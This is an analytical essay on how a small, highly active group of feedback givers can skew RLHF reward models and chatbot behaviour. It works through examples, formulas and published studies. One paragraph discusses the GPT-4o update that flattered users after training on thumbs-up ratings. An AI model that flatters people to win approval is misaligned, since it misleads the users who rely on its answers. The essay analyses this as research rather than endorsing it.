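A filter like this could easily make the data more concentrated. A user who chooses at random has a one in eight chance of picking the stronger model three times out of three, so the company can't learn much about people who give little feedback. It can judge its most active users with much more confidence, so if it keeps only people it is sure about, it will mostly keep heavy users. A user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would also look careless.

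Pressing a button such as Meta's "Love" reaction is easier than comparing two answers, but users still rarely do it. Han and colleagues' training set contained about 100,000 messages with a heart. The published figures are all for messages rather than people, so the hearts could have come from 100,000 people or from a few thousand.

Feedback may be strongly skewed, because the number of hearts someone gives is the number of answers they receive multiplied by how often they heart an answer. If 10% of users receive half of all answers and are twice as likely as other people to heart each one, they will give two thirds of the hearts. If heavy users react less readily than others, perhaps because the novelty has worn off, hearts will be less concentrated than use. Nobody outside Meta knows whether heavy users react more or less readily than others.

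The hearts also came disproportionately from conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing. After the chatbot was trained on them, the rate of Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues did not report whether people who use a chatbot as a companion talk to it more than most, though that seems plausible.

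Unequal participation can distort the test of a new model as well as its training. Han and colleagues assigned users at random to different versions of the chatbot and compared the rates of Love reactions, treating every prompt as an independent trial. With a million prompts per version and a rate of one in a thousand, the original version would have received about 1,000 Love reactions. The moderately trained version received 9.7% more, or about 97 extra. A few dozen enthusiastic users who happened to land in one group could produce a difference of that size. The 9.7% increase was only just statistically significant, and it would lose significance if the true margin of error were 8% wider than the one they calculated, which is quite possible if some people gave many Love reactions. The 28% increase for the most heavily trained version is much safer, because the margin of error would have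 to be three times as wide for it to lose significance.

Predicted Love reactions can also influence which models a company releases. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in Love reactions when real users tried them. Han and colleagues suggested using the score, alongside other checks, to block any version predicted to lower the rate of Love reactions. If a small group gives most of these reactions, its preferences would help determine whether everyone else gets a new model, as well as how that model talks.

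The GPT-4o update that flattered people is the best-known case of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings going wrong. It shows that companies train popular products on such ratings, but it is not evidence that the most active users were responsible. If most people are slightly more likely to give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them, ratings spread evenly across all users would also push a model towards flattery. OpenAI could test whether heavy users were responsible by training a reward model on the same ratings with each user counting equally. If that model still favoured the flattering answers, heavy users were not the cause.

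### How far the comparison with posting holds

Paid feedback can be as concentrated as posting on Twitter, as Anthropic's was, but Twitter is a poor guide to whether it will be. Each worker's share depends on whom a company hires, how it pays them and which tasks it sends them, so another company could easily have divided the work much more evenly. Paid data more reliably comes from a small number of people, and the comparison with microblogs doesn't help predict that.

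Public voting resembles posting more closely, because people decide how much to contribute. Participation is still skewed, but less than the 86% from Twitter would suggest. On Arena, the top 10% of voters probably cast about half of the votes, so it is borderline whether a small minority gives most of the feedback. OpenAssistant also let people choose how much to contribute, but it awarded them points, and its most active users may well have had a larger share than Arena's.

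Feedback buttons inside products have the most in common with posting. Pressing one takes a second and is voluntary, and the same people can do it every day for years. These buttons are also the one source without a published measurement of concentration, so the figure from Twitter is only a reasonable first guess for them.

Companies that run such products could quickly replace the guess with a measurement, since they generally know which account pressed which button. But laboratories seldom publish how many judgements each person gave, or even summaries such as the share given by the most active people or the effective number of contributors, which would not identify anyone. Anthropic's figure of 20 workers is a rare exception, and Bai and colleagues mentioned it only while explaining how the company chose which workers to keep.

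## When over-representation becomes bias

An invented population can serve as a running example. In it, 10% of people give 86% of the comparisons, the same top share that Sysomos reported for Twitter, and within each group everyone gives equally many. The question is whether a chatbot should answer in style A or style B. Among the active 10%, 70% of people prefer A. Among the other 90%, 45% do. In the data, A wins

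0.86 × 70% + 0.14 × 45% = 66.5%

of the comparisons. If each person had one vote, A would get

0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 45% = 47.5%

and lose. A developer who took the raw data for the public's verdict would choose the style that most people like less.

This reversal has two separate causes. The active minority has a larger share of the data than of the population, which is over-representation, and it likes A more than other people do, which is a preference gap. Figures on how unevenly people give feedback are relevant only to over-representation, and they aren't enough to determine whether it exists. Whether a group's share is too large depends on the target population, meaning the people or uses that the feedback should represent, so someone has to choose that population first.

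### Whom the feedback should stand for

Counting each person once gives the figure of 47.5%. The case for this is that the amount of feedback someone gives mostly reflects their free time, job or pay. Anthropic paid its workers per task, for example, which probably led some to give more comparisons than others, but that doesn't entitle them to more say in how a chatbot talks. Someone who opens the chatbot once a month also has as much right to a suitable answer that day as anyone else.

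A developer could instead count each use once. If a programmer gets fifty answers a day and her neighbour gets one a week, a style that annoys the programmer spoils far more answers than one that annoys her neighbour. A company that wants as many good answers as possible should therefore care about the average conversation rather than the average person. Suppose the active 10% in the running example have half of all conversations. Then A is the preferred style in 57.5% of conversations, and the raw data gives the right winner, though by too wide a margin. A is preferred in most conversations whenever the active group has more than 20% of them.

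Counting uses rather than people makes the target drift towards those the chatbot already suits, because people who dislike its current style use it less or leave. Use is also an unreliable sign of satisfaction. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four models side by side. The model that someone wrote to first or most matched their stated preference only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

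The remaining option is to give more weight to the people most affected by an answer. A patient who asks one question about a drug dose has more at stake than someone who asks for a hundred limericks. Some of those affected never use the chatbot, such as a tenant whose landlord uses it to draft an eviction letter. This approach is attractive for answers that can do harm, but the developer has to judge how much is at stake in each conversation because logs don't record it. Under this approach, the active minority should count for less than its 10% if the stakes fall mainly on occasional users, and for more if they fall mainly on people who rely on a chatbot for daily companionship.

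The partisan majority on X has depended on whether the target is its users or their political posts. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, estimated the site's partisan balance from the American National Election Studies, which are large surveys of US citizens. In 2024, Democratic voters slightly outnumbered Republican voters among X's users. The Democratic lead shrank sharply when Törnberg weighted people by how often they visited, and Republicans had a modest majority when he weighted them by how often they posted about politics. The size of that majority is uncertain because he had to convert survey answers such as "multiple times per day" into rough numbers of posts. Even so, a developer who wanted to represent X's users but trained on their political posts would have started with a Republican majority instead of a Democratic one.

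Defenders of the raw data can reply that heavy users deserve their extra influence because they know the product best. Some evidence suggests that experience helps. *Learning curves*, a 2026 report by Anthropic, compared people who had signed up for the company's chatbot, Claude, at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users had successful conversations, as judged by Claude itself, about five percentage points more often. The difference was about three points between people doing the same task, and about four when the report also adjusted for the model, the kind of use and the country.

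The report measured how long people had been customers, not how much they used the product, and it didn't include people who had given up on Claude. Even if heavy users are more skilled, a success rate a few points higher can hardly justify the imbalance in the running example, where each active person has 55 times as much influence on the data as each of the others. People who are skilled at getting good answers may also not know what a beginner needs, since an expert may prefer a terse reply that a beginner can't follow. Long-standing and new users also ask for different things, so a veteran's experience with one kind of task is a poor reason to let them decide what makes a good answer for another. The tasks with the longest-standing users included AI research and revising manuscripts, while those with the newest users included writing haikus, checking sports scores and planning food for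 parties.

### What a contributor's judgement is for

People who say that heavy users know best are treating feedback as a source of knowledge, while those who want one vote per person may be treating it as a kind of election. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely say which they intend, and describes three roles that contributors can play: extension, evidence and authority. Each role gives a different reason to care who contributes.

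Under extension, contributors apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences as researchers, and tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If extension is the aim, contributors don't need to resemble the public. Relying on a few very productive workers may be an advantage, because the company can train and check them more easily, but a worker who misunderstands the instructions may repeat the mistake thousands of times.

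When feedback is treated as evidence, a judgement matters because it helps the designers find out either a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether a joke is offensive. For facts, the pool should include people who know the subject and people with varied lives, because those exposed to a harm often notice it when others do not. That is a good argument for giving extra weight to the people most affected. Evidence about facts is weaker when a few people supply most of the judgements, because a thousand judgements from one person repeat that person's mistakes, whereas the mistakes of a thousand people may partly cancel. For a community's opinion, feedback works like a poll, so an over-represented group distorts the result.

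If contributors are treated as having authority, they resemble a small legislature, and their judgement binds the designers because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. Coyne thinks they can have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the company has agreed to be bound by them. Volunteers on a voting site don't meet the first condition, because they chose themselves. Over-representation is also objectionable here even when there is no preference gap, because a legislature in which one member casts 4% of the votes is unfair even if that member always votes with the majority.

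Coyne recommends matching the public's role to the question. The company may decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds cheerful or formal. Whether an expression is offensive depends on what a community thinks, so the company should consult a sample of that community. For a politically controversial question, such as whether the chatbot should say who won a disputed election, Coyne favours binding input from representatives of the public. A developer could therefore reasonably count each person once for political questions while asking only pharmacists about drug doses. This would require separate feedback for each kind of question, and someone would still have to decide how much each kind should count.

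### The size of the error

Once a developer has chosen a target, the error in the raw data follows from two numbers. Let the active group supply a fraction q of the comparisons and make up a fraction w of the target. Let a be the fraction of the active group that prefers answer A, and b the fraction of everyone else. Then

share for A in the data = qa + (1 − q)b = b + q(a − b)

share for A in the target = wa + (1 − w)b = b + w(a − b)

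and subtracting the second line from the first gives

error = (q − w) × (a − b).

The error is the active group's excess share multiplied by the preference gap. In the running example the excess share is 0.86 − 0.10, or 0.76, and the gap is 0.70 − 0.45, or 0.25. Their product is 0.19, which is the difference between 66.5% and 47.5%. Changing the target changes w and leaves everything else alone:

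| What the target counts | Active group's share of the target | Share for A in the target | Error in the raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person once | 10% | 47.5% | 19 points |
| Each use once, if the active group has half of them | 50% | 57.5% | 9 points |
| What is at stake, if the active group has 5% of it | 5% | 46.3% | 20.3 points |

If either number is zero, there is no error. Suppose that 55% of the active group and 55% of everyone else prefer A. The active group could then supply 10%, 86% or 99.9% of the comparisons, and A would still win 55% of them. (A very small active group may still differ from everyone else by luck.)

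The more evenly people are divided, the smaller the gap needed to reverse a majority. If 47.5% of the population prefers A, an error of just over 2.5 points is enough, which takes a gap of only 3.3 points when the excess share is 0.76. If 30% prefers A, the gap must be more than 26 points. Over-representation is therefore most likely to change the winner on matters of taste, where opinion is close to even, and least likely to do so when one answer is plainly better.

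Even if each person judges only once, active users are over-represented when the developer collects the data quickly. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem for A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Its example is a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on any given day with a probability of one half. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, two thirds of them heavy users, although heavy users are only half of the population. With the 25-point gap from the running example, this excess of one sixth would cause an error of about four points. A two-day test would reach about 75 of the light users and cut the error to just under two points. On real websites the error shrinks more slowly because some people visit very rarely. Wang and colleagues show that doubling the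 length of a test then only about halves the error.

Dividing people into an active group and everyone else is a simplification, since activity varies by degrees. A more general formula comes from survey research. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) splits the error of a survey into three factors: the correlation between a person's opinion and whether the survey recorded it, the scarcity of the data, and the variety of opinion in the population. The same algebra works for people who contribute unequally. If the target counts each of N people once,

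error = r × √(N/N_eff − 1) × σ,

where r is the correlation between how many comparisons a person gives and whether they prefer A, N_eff is the effective number of contributors, and σ is the standard deviation of the preference, which is close to 0.5 when opinion is evenly divided. In the running example, N_eff is 13.5% of N, so the square root is 2.53, and the correlation works out at 0.15. Multiplying 0.15 by 2.53 and 0.5 gives 0.19 again.

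A correlation of 0.15 is weak. Knowing how active someone is would barely improve a guess about which style they like, yet the error is 19 points. Much weaker correlations matter when the data covers only a small part of the population. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives the example of 2.3 million American voters, about 1% of the electorate, whose answers predicted Donald Trump's share of the vote no better than those of about 400 randomly chosen people would have. By the same formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.005. A developer therefore can't assume that the error is small because heavy and light users seem similar.

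### How active users of Twitter differ from others

The best measurements of the gap between the most active users and the rest come from Wojcik and Hughes's survey of Twitter users. The most active 10% of users wrote 80% of the tweets, so their excess share was 0.70. Counting each tweet once, instead of each user once, would therefore shift the result on each question by 0.70 times the gap on that question.

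| | Top 10% by tweets | Other 90% | Shift from counting tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweeted about politics in the last 30 days | 42% | 13% | 20.3 points |
| Are women | 65% | 48% | 11.9 points |
| Say women still face significant obstacles | 69% | 62% | 4.9 points |
| Say immigrants strengthen American society | 70% | 65% | 3.5 points |
| Are or lean Democratic | 61% | 60% | 0.7 points |
| Say Black people are treated less fairly than white people | 64% | 64% | 0 points |

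The concentration is the same in every row, but the shift ranges from zero to 20 points. These shifts assume that the busiest members of the top group resemble its other members. The active users behaved very differently from everyone else and were much more often women, but their opinions were similar. Even the gaps of five and seven points may be due to chance. Wojcik and Hughes put the margin of error for all 2,791 people at three points, which implies a margin of more than nine points for a group a tenth of that size. So a large difference in demographics or behaviour does not imply a large difference in preferences.

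Pew Research Center made a similar comparison in 2021 between people who had averaged at least 20 tweets a month since joining and everyone else. The two groups again had broadly similar attitudes. This time the heavier users differed in age rather than sex, with 44% of them under 30, compared with 20% of the others. They were more than twice as likely to use Twitter to express their opinions (77% to 29%) and about twice as likely to have been harassed there (24% to 11%), yet less likely to consider the tone of discussion a major problem. The small gaps on immigration and race are therefore weak evidence that heavy and light users would rate a chatbot alike, because a comparison of two chatbot answers is an opinion about the product, and heavy and light users of Twitter differed in their opinions of Twitter.

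The gap can also change quickly. According to Törnberg, Democratic voters led by about 45 percentage points in political posts on Twitter in 2020. By 2024 the balance had swung by about 50 points, mainly because Democrats kept visiting but posted much less. Yet Wojcik and Hughes found almost no partisan gap between heavy tweeters and others in late 2018. The results are compatible because Wojcik and Hughes ranked people by all their tweets, while Törnberg weighted them by political posts alone. Similarly, the people who judge the most chatbot answers about politics may have unusual tastes even if those who judge the most answers overall are typical.

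### How active chatbot users differ from others

Chen and colleagues found that Arena votes from identifiers with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than other votes in the same month. The average rate of such votes was about 17%. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes. If they differed from everyone else by the same 2.56 points, the 21 points by which their share of votes exceeds their share of identifiers would raise the overall "both are bad" rate by only about half a percentage point.

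The main trend Chen and colleagues found was that voters rejected both answers more and more often even though the models had not changed. They also checked whether the most active voters caused this trend. The rejection rate rose by 1.71 points a month with everyone included and by 1.65 without the most active 1%, so the heaviest voters did not cause it. But this doesn't show that they prefer the same answers as other people, since two groups can become stricter at the same pace while disagreeing about which answer is better.

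Stricter standards matter more for thumbs-down buttons, which record something very similar to a "both are bad" vote, than for training on comparisons, which leaves those votes out. As voters became stricter in 2024, they picked the stronger of the two models about as often as before. This is weak evidence that experience changes people's standards more than their choices, because it concerns all voters together and because the number of votes someone has cast on Arena is a poor measure of how much they use chatbots. People who cast their first recorded vote in 2024 were already stricter than the newcomers of 2023, presumably because they had used better chatbots elsewhere.

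The evidence on OpenAssistant covers its volunteers' demographics but not their preferences. Kilcher and colleagues surveyed volunteers on the project's Discord server and reported that 89.1% of respondents identified as male and that their median age was 26. Only 270 people answered, about 2% of the project's volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues expected active contributors to be more likely to answer, so the survey may describe the people who produced most of the data better than the volunteers as a whole. We cannot tell from the survey whether these two groups differed, and nobody has shown that young men rank answers to most questions differently from other people.

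Very few published studies have compared which answers heavy and light chatbot users prefer. The closest evidence is a study by Kirk and colleagues of people whose use grew. Its 530 participants came from a group of 1,500 who had written in 2023 how they wanted AI systems to behave. By September 2025, 76% of the 530 used such systems more often than before, and the share using them daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet when they reread their statements, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Fewer than half made any edits, mostly small ones. The only wish that became significantly more common was for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50%.

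If heavy use changed what people want, a sixfold rise in daily use should have had a larger effect. But people can easily agree with a general statement they once wrote themselves, and people with the same general wishes may still choose different answers. The study also cannot rule out that people who become heavy users wanted different things from the start.

A second result from the same experiment suggests large gaps between people are uncommon. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on the pooled judgements of all 1,500 people and another that also adapted to each individual. Participants rated the individually adapted model only about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale, while both beat the original model by at least four points. So most of the benefit came from tastes people shared, such as a preference for longer, more specific answers. But the training data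 had only about 46 ratings per person, and a company with years of each user's clicks might find larger differences.

Two smaller studies bear on the question indirectly. *Beyond Average Gains* (2026) asked participants to evaluate two AI systems for learning. How often they had used chatbots before was related to two of their evaluations of the standard system but to none of their evaluations of the alternative, so the gap between frequent and infrequent users may depend on which system they are judging. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) found that frequent ChatGPT users wrote shorter prompts and wrote them faster. Like the political tweeting in the Pew data, this is a difference in behaviour and need not imply a difference in which answers people like.

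Some recorded judgements may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion, especially on abstract or value-laden questions. When they removed the least consistent contributors from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing people at random would also have flipped some verdicts, because fewer judgements would remain, but average ratings also moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of whom to count can therefore change many majorities in real feedback data, although they sorted people by consistency, not activity.

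Random answers also make a preference gap look smaller than it is. If a fifth of the judgements in each group were random, a true gap of 25 points would appear as 20. If only light users gave random answers, their apparent preference would move from the true 45% in the running example towards 50%.

The 25-point gap in the running example is an assumption, and it is large compared with the attitude gaps measured on Twitter. With a five-point gap and the same concentration, the error would be 3.8 points, enough to reverse the result only if the population were already almost evenly divided.

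## How uneven contributions shape a reward model

In the running example, answer A wins 66.5% of the comparisons but would win only 47.5% if each person had one vote. Fitting the reward model and then training the system on its scores can each make this 19-point error larger or smaller before it reaches users.

### From shares to scores

Suppose that contributors have compared A and B many times, and that A won a fraction p of the comparisons. Let d be the gap between the two scores, and P the chance of A winning that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for that gap. The average loss for the pair is

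loss = −[p ln P + (1 − p) ln(1 − P)].

A small increase in d changes the loss by P − p times that increase. Training therefore widens the gap while P is below p, narrows it while P is above p, and settles where the two are equal. Setting P = p in the formula and solving for d gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is the log-odds of A's share. For the raw data this comes to +0.69, and for one vote per person it comes to −0.10. The sign matters most, because it determines which answer the system learns to prefer. The table shows how the gap changes as the active 10% of people give more of the comparisons, while 70% of them and 45% of the others go on preferring A.

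| Active group's share of the comparisons | A's share of the comparisons | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (one vote each) | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 47% (the estimate for Arena's top 10%) | 56.8% | +0.27 |
| 86% (Twitter in 2009) | 66.5% | +0.69 |
| 100% | 70% | +0.85 |

The winner reverses once the active group's share exceeds 20%, well short of Twitter's concentration. At 86%, the score gap has moved more than four fifths of the way from the population's value to the value the active group alone would produce. This makes the strong version of the argument's conclusion nearly true, that the reward model scores answers as if the minority were the only users. But this depends on the 25-point preference gap. If only 50% of the active group preferred A, the score gap would move from −0.18 to −0.03, and B would still win.

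Suppose 1,000 people give 10,000 comparisons, with 100 active people giving 86 each and the other 900 giving about 1.6 each. If an active person who always chose A switched to B, the score gap would shrink by about 0.04. If one of the others did the same, it would shrink by about 0.0007. An active person therefore has about 55 times as much influence on the scores as one of the others, in proportion to the number of comparisons each gives.

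Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved more generally in *MaxMin-RLHF* that, for any number of groups, the best-fitting probability is the average of the groups' own probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback.

The log-odds formula is exact only for a pair that many people have judged. OpenAI mostly collected one verdict per comparison for InstructGPT, and a single verdict on its own would make the best-fitting gap infinite. A real reward model avoids this because it uses the same parameters for every pair, so changing one gap changes others. It may learn that short paragraphs tend to beat long lists, and the log-odds then apply roughly to that whole class of comparisons. An active contributor's taste for paragraphs can therefore affect answers to questions the contributor never saw.

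### From scores to behaviour

A score gap of 0.69 means A is moderately more popular in the data. A learning algorithm that only maximises the average score will still choose A every time, because each B would lower the average. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51–49 split, after which the system gives everyone the majority's answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that, near a tie, a tiny shift in the shares switches every answer from one option to the other.

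Developers limit this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new system's probabilities are from the old ones. For two answers, the best policy under this penalty satisfies

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(d/β).

If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the trained system will choose A this often:

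| β | Trained on the raw data | Trained with one vote per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 79.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 26.9% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.7% |

When β is 1, the system's behaviour matches the shares in the data. When β is 0.1, the system trained on the raw data gives almost everyone A, although most people prefer B.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average score pushes a model towards a single answer, and that the penalty only counteracts this and needs careful tuning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that, on planning tasks, a larger penalty preserved variety but lowered accuracy in training, so a developer has some reason to keep it small.

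The penalty also keeps the system close to its starting model, whose preferences may not resemble the public's. If the starting model chooses A only 10% of the time and β is 1, training on the raw data raises this to 18%, far below the 47.5% of people who prefer A. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers at random from two small language models and found that the starting model often gave one answer in a pair nearly all the probability. They suspect this is because the answers differ in length, since a longer text is usually much less probable. In such cases the starting model can affect the result more than the contributors do, however active they are.

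Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the system gives each answer as often as the scores imply. In their tests, a version of this reduced the mismatch between scores and behaviour by 29% on one model and 41% on the other. With uneven data, however, the method would reproduce the wrong percentages, such as 66.5% for A in the running example.

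Giving everyone the same style can also serve people better than a mixture. If the system always chose B, 52.5% of people would get the style they prefer. If it mixed the two styles in the population's proportions without knowing who was asking, 50.1% would. If it always chose A, 47.5% would. The harm in this example therefore comes from choosing A instead of B, which gives five fewer people in a hundred the style they prefer. That is a small loss for one question, but a style preference can affect most conversations, and the same people would lose out each time.

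### What the pooled score stands for

The reward model would also learn a gap of +0.69 if every person chose A about two times in three. It can't distinguish a population in which everyone mildly prefers A from one that is sharply divided, because it never receives the contributor's identity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model.

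With enough data and randomly chosen pairs, a pooled reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, the average chance that an answer beats another picked at random. This is equivalent to a well-known voting rule. In feedback data, however, each comparison counts as a vote, so someone who gives 86 comparisons votes 86 times.

A Borda count measures how often people prefer an answer to the alternatives, but not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges and learns from its customers whether to mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other information, so the chatbot learns to leave out the grant, even though poorer students badly need to know about it.

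Uneven participation adds to this problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 80% of the students are rich, and that mentioning the grant lowers each rich student's satisfaction by one unit but raises each poorer student's by 20. Mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 3.2 units, yet with one comparison per student, an answer that mentions it loses 80% of the time and scores 1.39 lower than one that doesn't. If the rich students also give four times as many comparisons each, they supply 94% of the data, and the gap grows to 2.77. Counting each student once would bring the gap back to 1.39, but the chatbot would still leave out the grant.

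Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons like these. The ranking is still correct in some cases, such as when people's disagreements amount to the same kind of random noise for every answer. The researchers warn that giving more weight to strong preferences carries its own risk, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something harmful.

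The pooled score can even favour an answer that nobody likes very much. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe three equally large groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average satisfaction, but under the Bradley–Terry formula they beat each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons and rank first. If the readers with the slight preference gave twice as many comparisons as anyone else, this would rise to 56%, so heavy contributors can decide a result that they hardly care about.

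Shirali and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the system on comparisons without a separate reward model, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. They also showed that the winning answer can depend on which answers people happen to compare. They used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric car, and treated the four possible replies as competing answers. A moderate change in how often each reply appeared in comparisons changed which one came first.

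Borda counts also reward dishonest voting. A contributor who wants A to win can vote against A's strongest rival whenever it appears, even when they think the other option is worse. Someone who gives hundreds of comparisons has many more chances to do this than someone who gives two.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much pooling people's comparisons can reduce average satisfaction. They describe the standard reward model as fitting a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the average satisfaction the best possible system would give to the average satisfaction the trained system gives. Every method has some distortion when each person gives only one comparison. For standard RLHF without a penalty, distortion is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum when people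 choose very consistently. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially as people choose more consistently. Gölz and colleagues assumed that every user gives the same number of comparisons, so these losses occur even when participation is equal.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, reduce the loss in user satisfaction by letting a system's answers depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested this by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single policy would have given 28% more satisfaction than a method that ignored groups, but only 8% more than their method. Their method requires knowing each user's groups in advance, and it has not been tested with contributors who give very different amounts of feedback.

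Developers may also be able to learn more from each judgement. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose as a sign of how strong their preference is, which makes it possible to estimate an average preference from anonymous data. But if a few people make most of the choices, the result is still an average over choices rather than people.

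Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range would reveal disagreement. They tested it on Anthropic's feedback data, in which contributors judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness judgments alone, 77% on harmlessness alone, and 53% on both together. The lower figure for the combined data revealed the conflict, even though the model had no information about which goal each contributor was following. A similar test might reveal where active contributors disagree with everyone else, but it could not show which side is over-represented.

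### Experiments in which a minority loses

To test what happens to a minority's preferences, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews using invented feedback. 80% of the feedback favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate human contributors with two different sets of preferences, and varied the number of contributors in each group. It then measured how often a single reward model agreed with each group's choices on new comparisons.

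| Majority to minority | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage to the minority happens as the ratio of comparisons from the two groups rises from 1:1 to 2:1. Under the log-odds formula, when the groups want opposite things, the score gap favors whichever group supplies more than half of the comparisons, and further imbalance only widens it. The reward model then predicts the minority's preferences less accurately than a coin toss.

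Chakraborty and colleagues varied the number of people, not how much each person contributed, but the loss treats the two the same way. If comparisons were as concentrated as activity on Twitter, with 10% of people giving 86% of them, the ratio in the data would be about 6:1, and the other 90% of people would be outweighed. They would not necessarily fare as badly as the minority in the experiment, whose preferences Chakraborty and colleagues had chosen to conflict with the majority's.

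The loss also appeared in the behaviour of trained systems, though less clearly. With equal groups, the minority's simulated judge preferred the trained system to its starting point 52% of the time, and at a ratio of 10:1 this fell to 45%. The test used only 50 questions, so chance could explain the difference, but the same pattern appeared with two other pairs of groups.

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts contributors into groups by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and repeatedly improves the system for whichever group is worst off. In the test above, it raised the minority's figure to 60%. But a reward model for a small group has little data to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF came close to treating the groups equally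 only when the minority made up about 20% of the data. Their alternative uses all of the data to learn what the groups have in common, and uses each group's own data only to learn how that group differs. People who rarely give feedback pose the same difficulty, because even a method designed to protect them needs data on their preferences.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *PAFO* that personalised reward models, which also receive information about the user, often don't solve this problem. On one benchmark, a standard reward model predicted 87.9% of the choices of users with common preferences and 56.7% of the choices of users with rare ones. Two personalised models did worse for the rare group, at 50.3% and 34.0%, while a third reached 70.3%. On another benchmark, the standard model scored 78.8% for common preferences and 31.5% for rare ones.

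Zhao and colleagues then trained a specialist model for each group and taught a single model to imitate whichever specialist suited the user. Its accuracy reached 75.0% and 74.5% for the rare groups, while its accuracy for the common groups rose on the first benchmark and barely changed on the second. The earlier models had been less accurate for the rare groups because they learned too little from the rarer data, not because serving the majority required it.

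### Prompts and personal style

In some datasets the most active contributors also write most of the prompts, as Anthropic's workers did. This gives them a second kind of influence, because a model can learn to recognise how they write. The best-known evidence comes from a 2019 study of a different kind of task. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets of questions or sentences that paid workers had written to test language models. OpenBookQA had 5,457 science questions from 84 workers, one of whom wrote 24% of them. CommonsenseQA had 11,096 questions from 132 workers. MNLI was much larger and less skewed, with 402,517 pairs of sentences from 380 workers.

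When Geva and colleagues gave the language model BERT the identity of the worker who wrote each example, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA (a rise that could be due to chance), and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. BERT could also often identify the most productive workers from the text alone, except on MNLI.

Finally, they tested the model on workers whose examples it had never seen. For each dataset, they held back five sets of five workers who had written little. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on all five sets was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random selection. The largest drop was measured on only about 44 questions, so its exact size is unreliable, but a drop in all five sets is hard to dismiss. Results on CommonsenseQA were mixed, and on MNLI the changes ranged from a fall of under five points to a rise of 2.5.

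Geva and colleagues tested whether models did worse on new workers' questions simply because those questions were harder. They moved 10–30% of a productive worker's examples into the training data. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so unfamiliar style was a large part of the problem. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed. MNLI was both larger and less skewed, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and skew.

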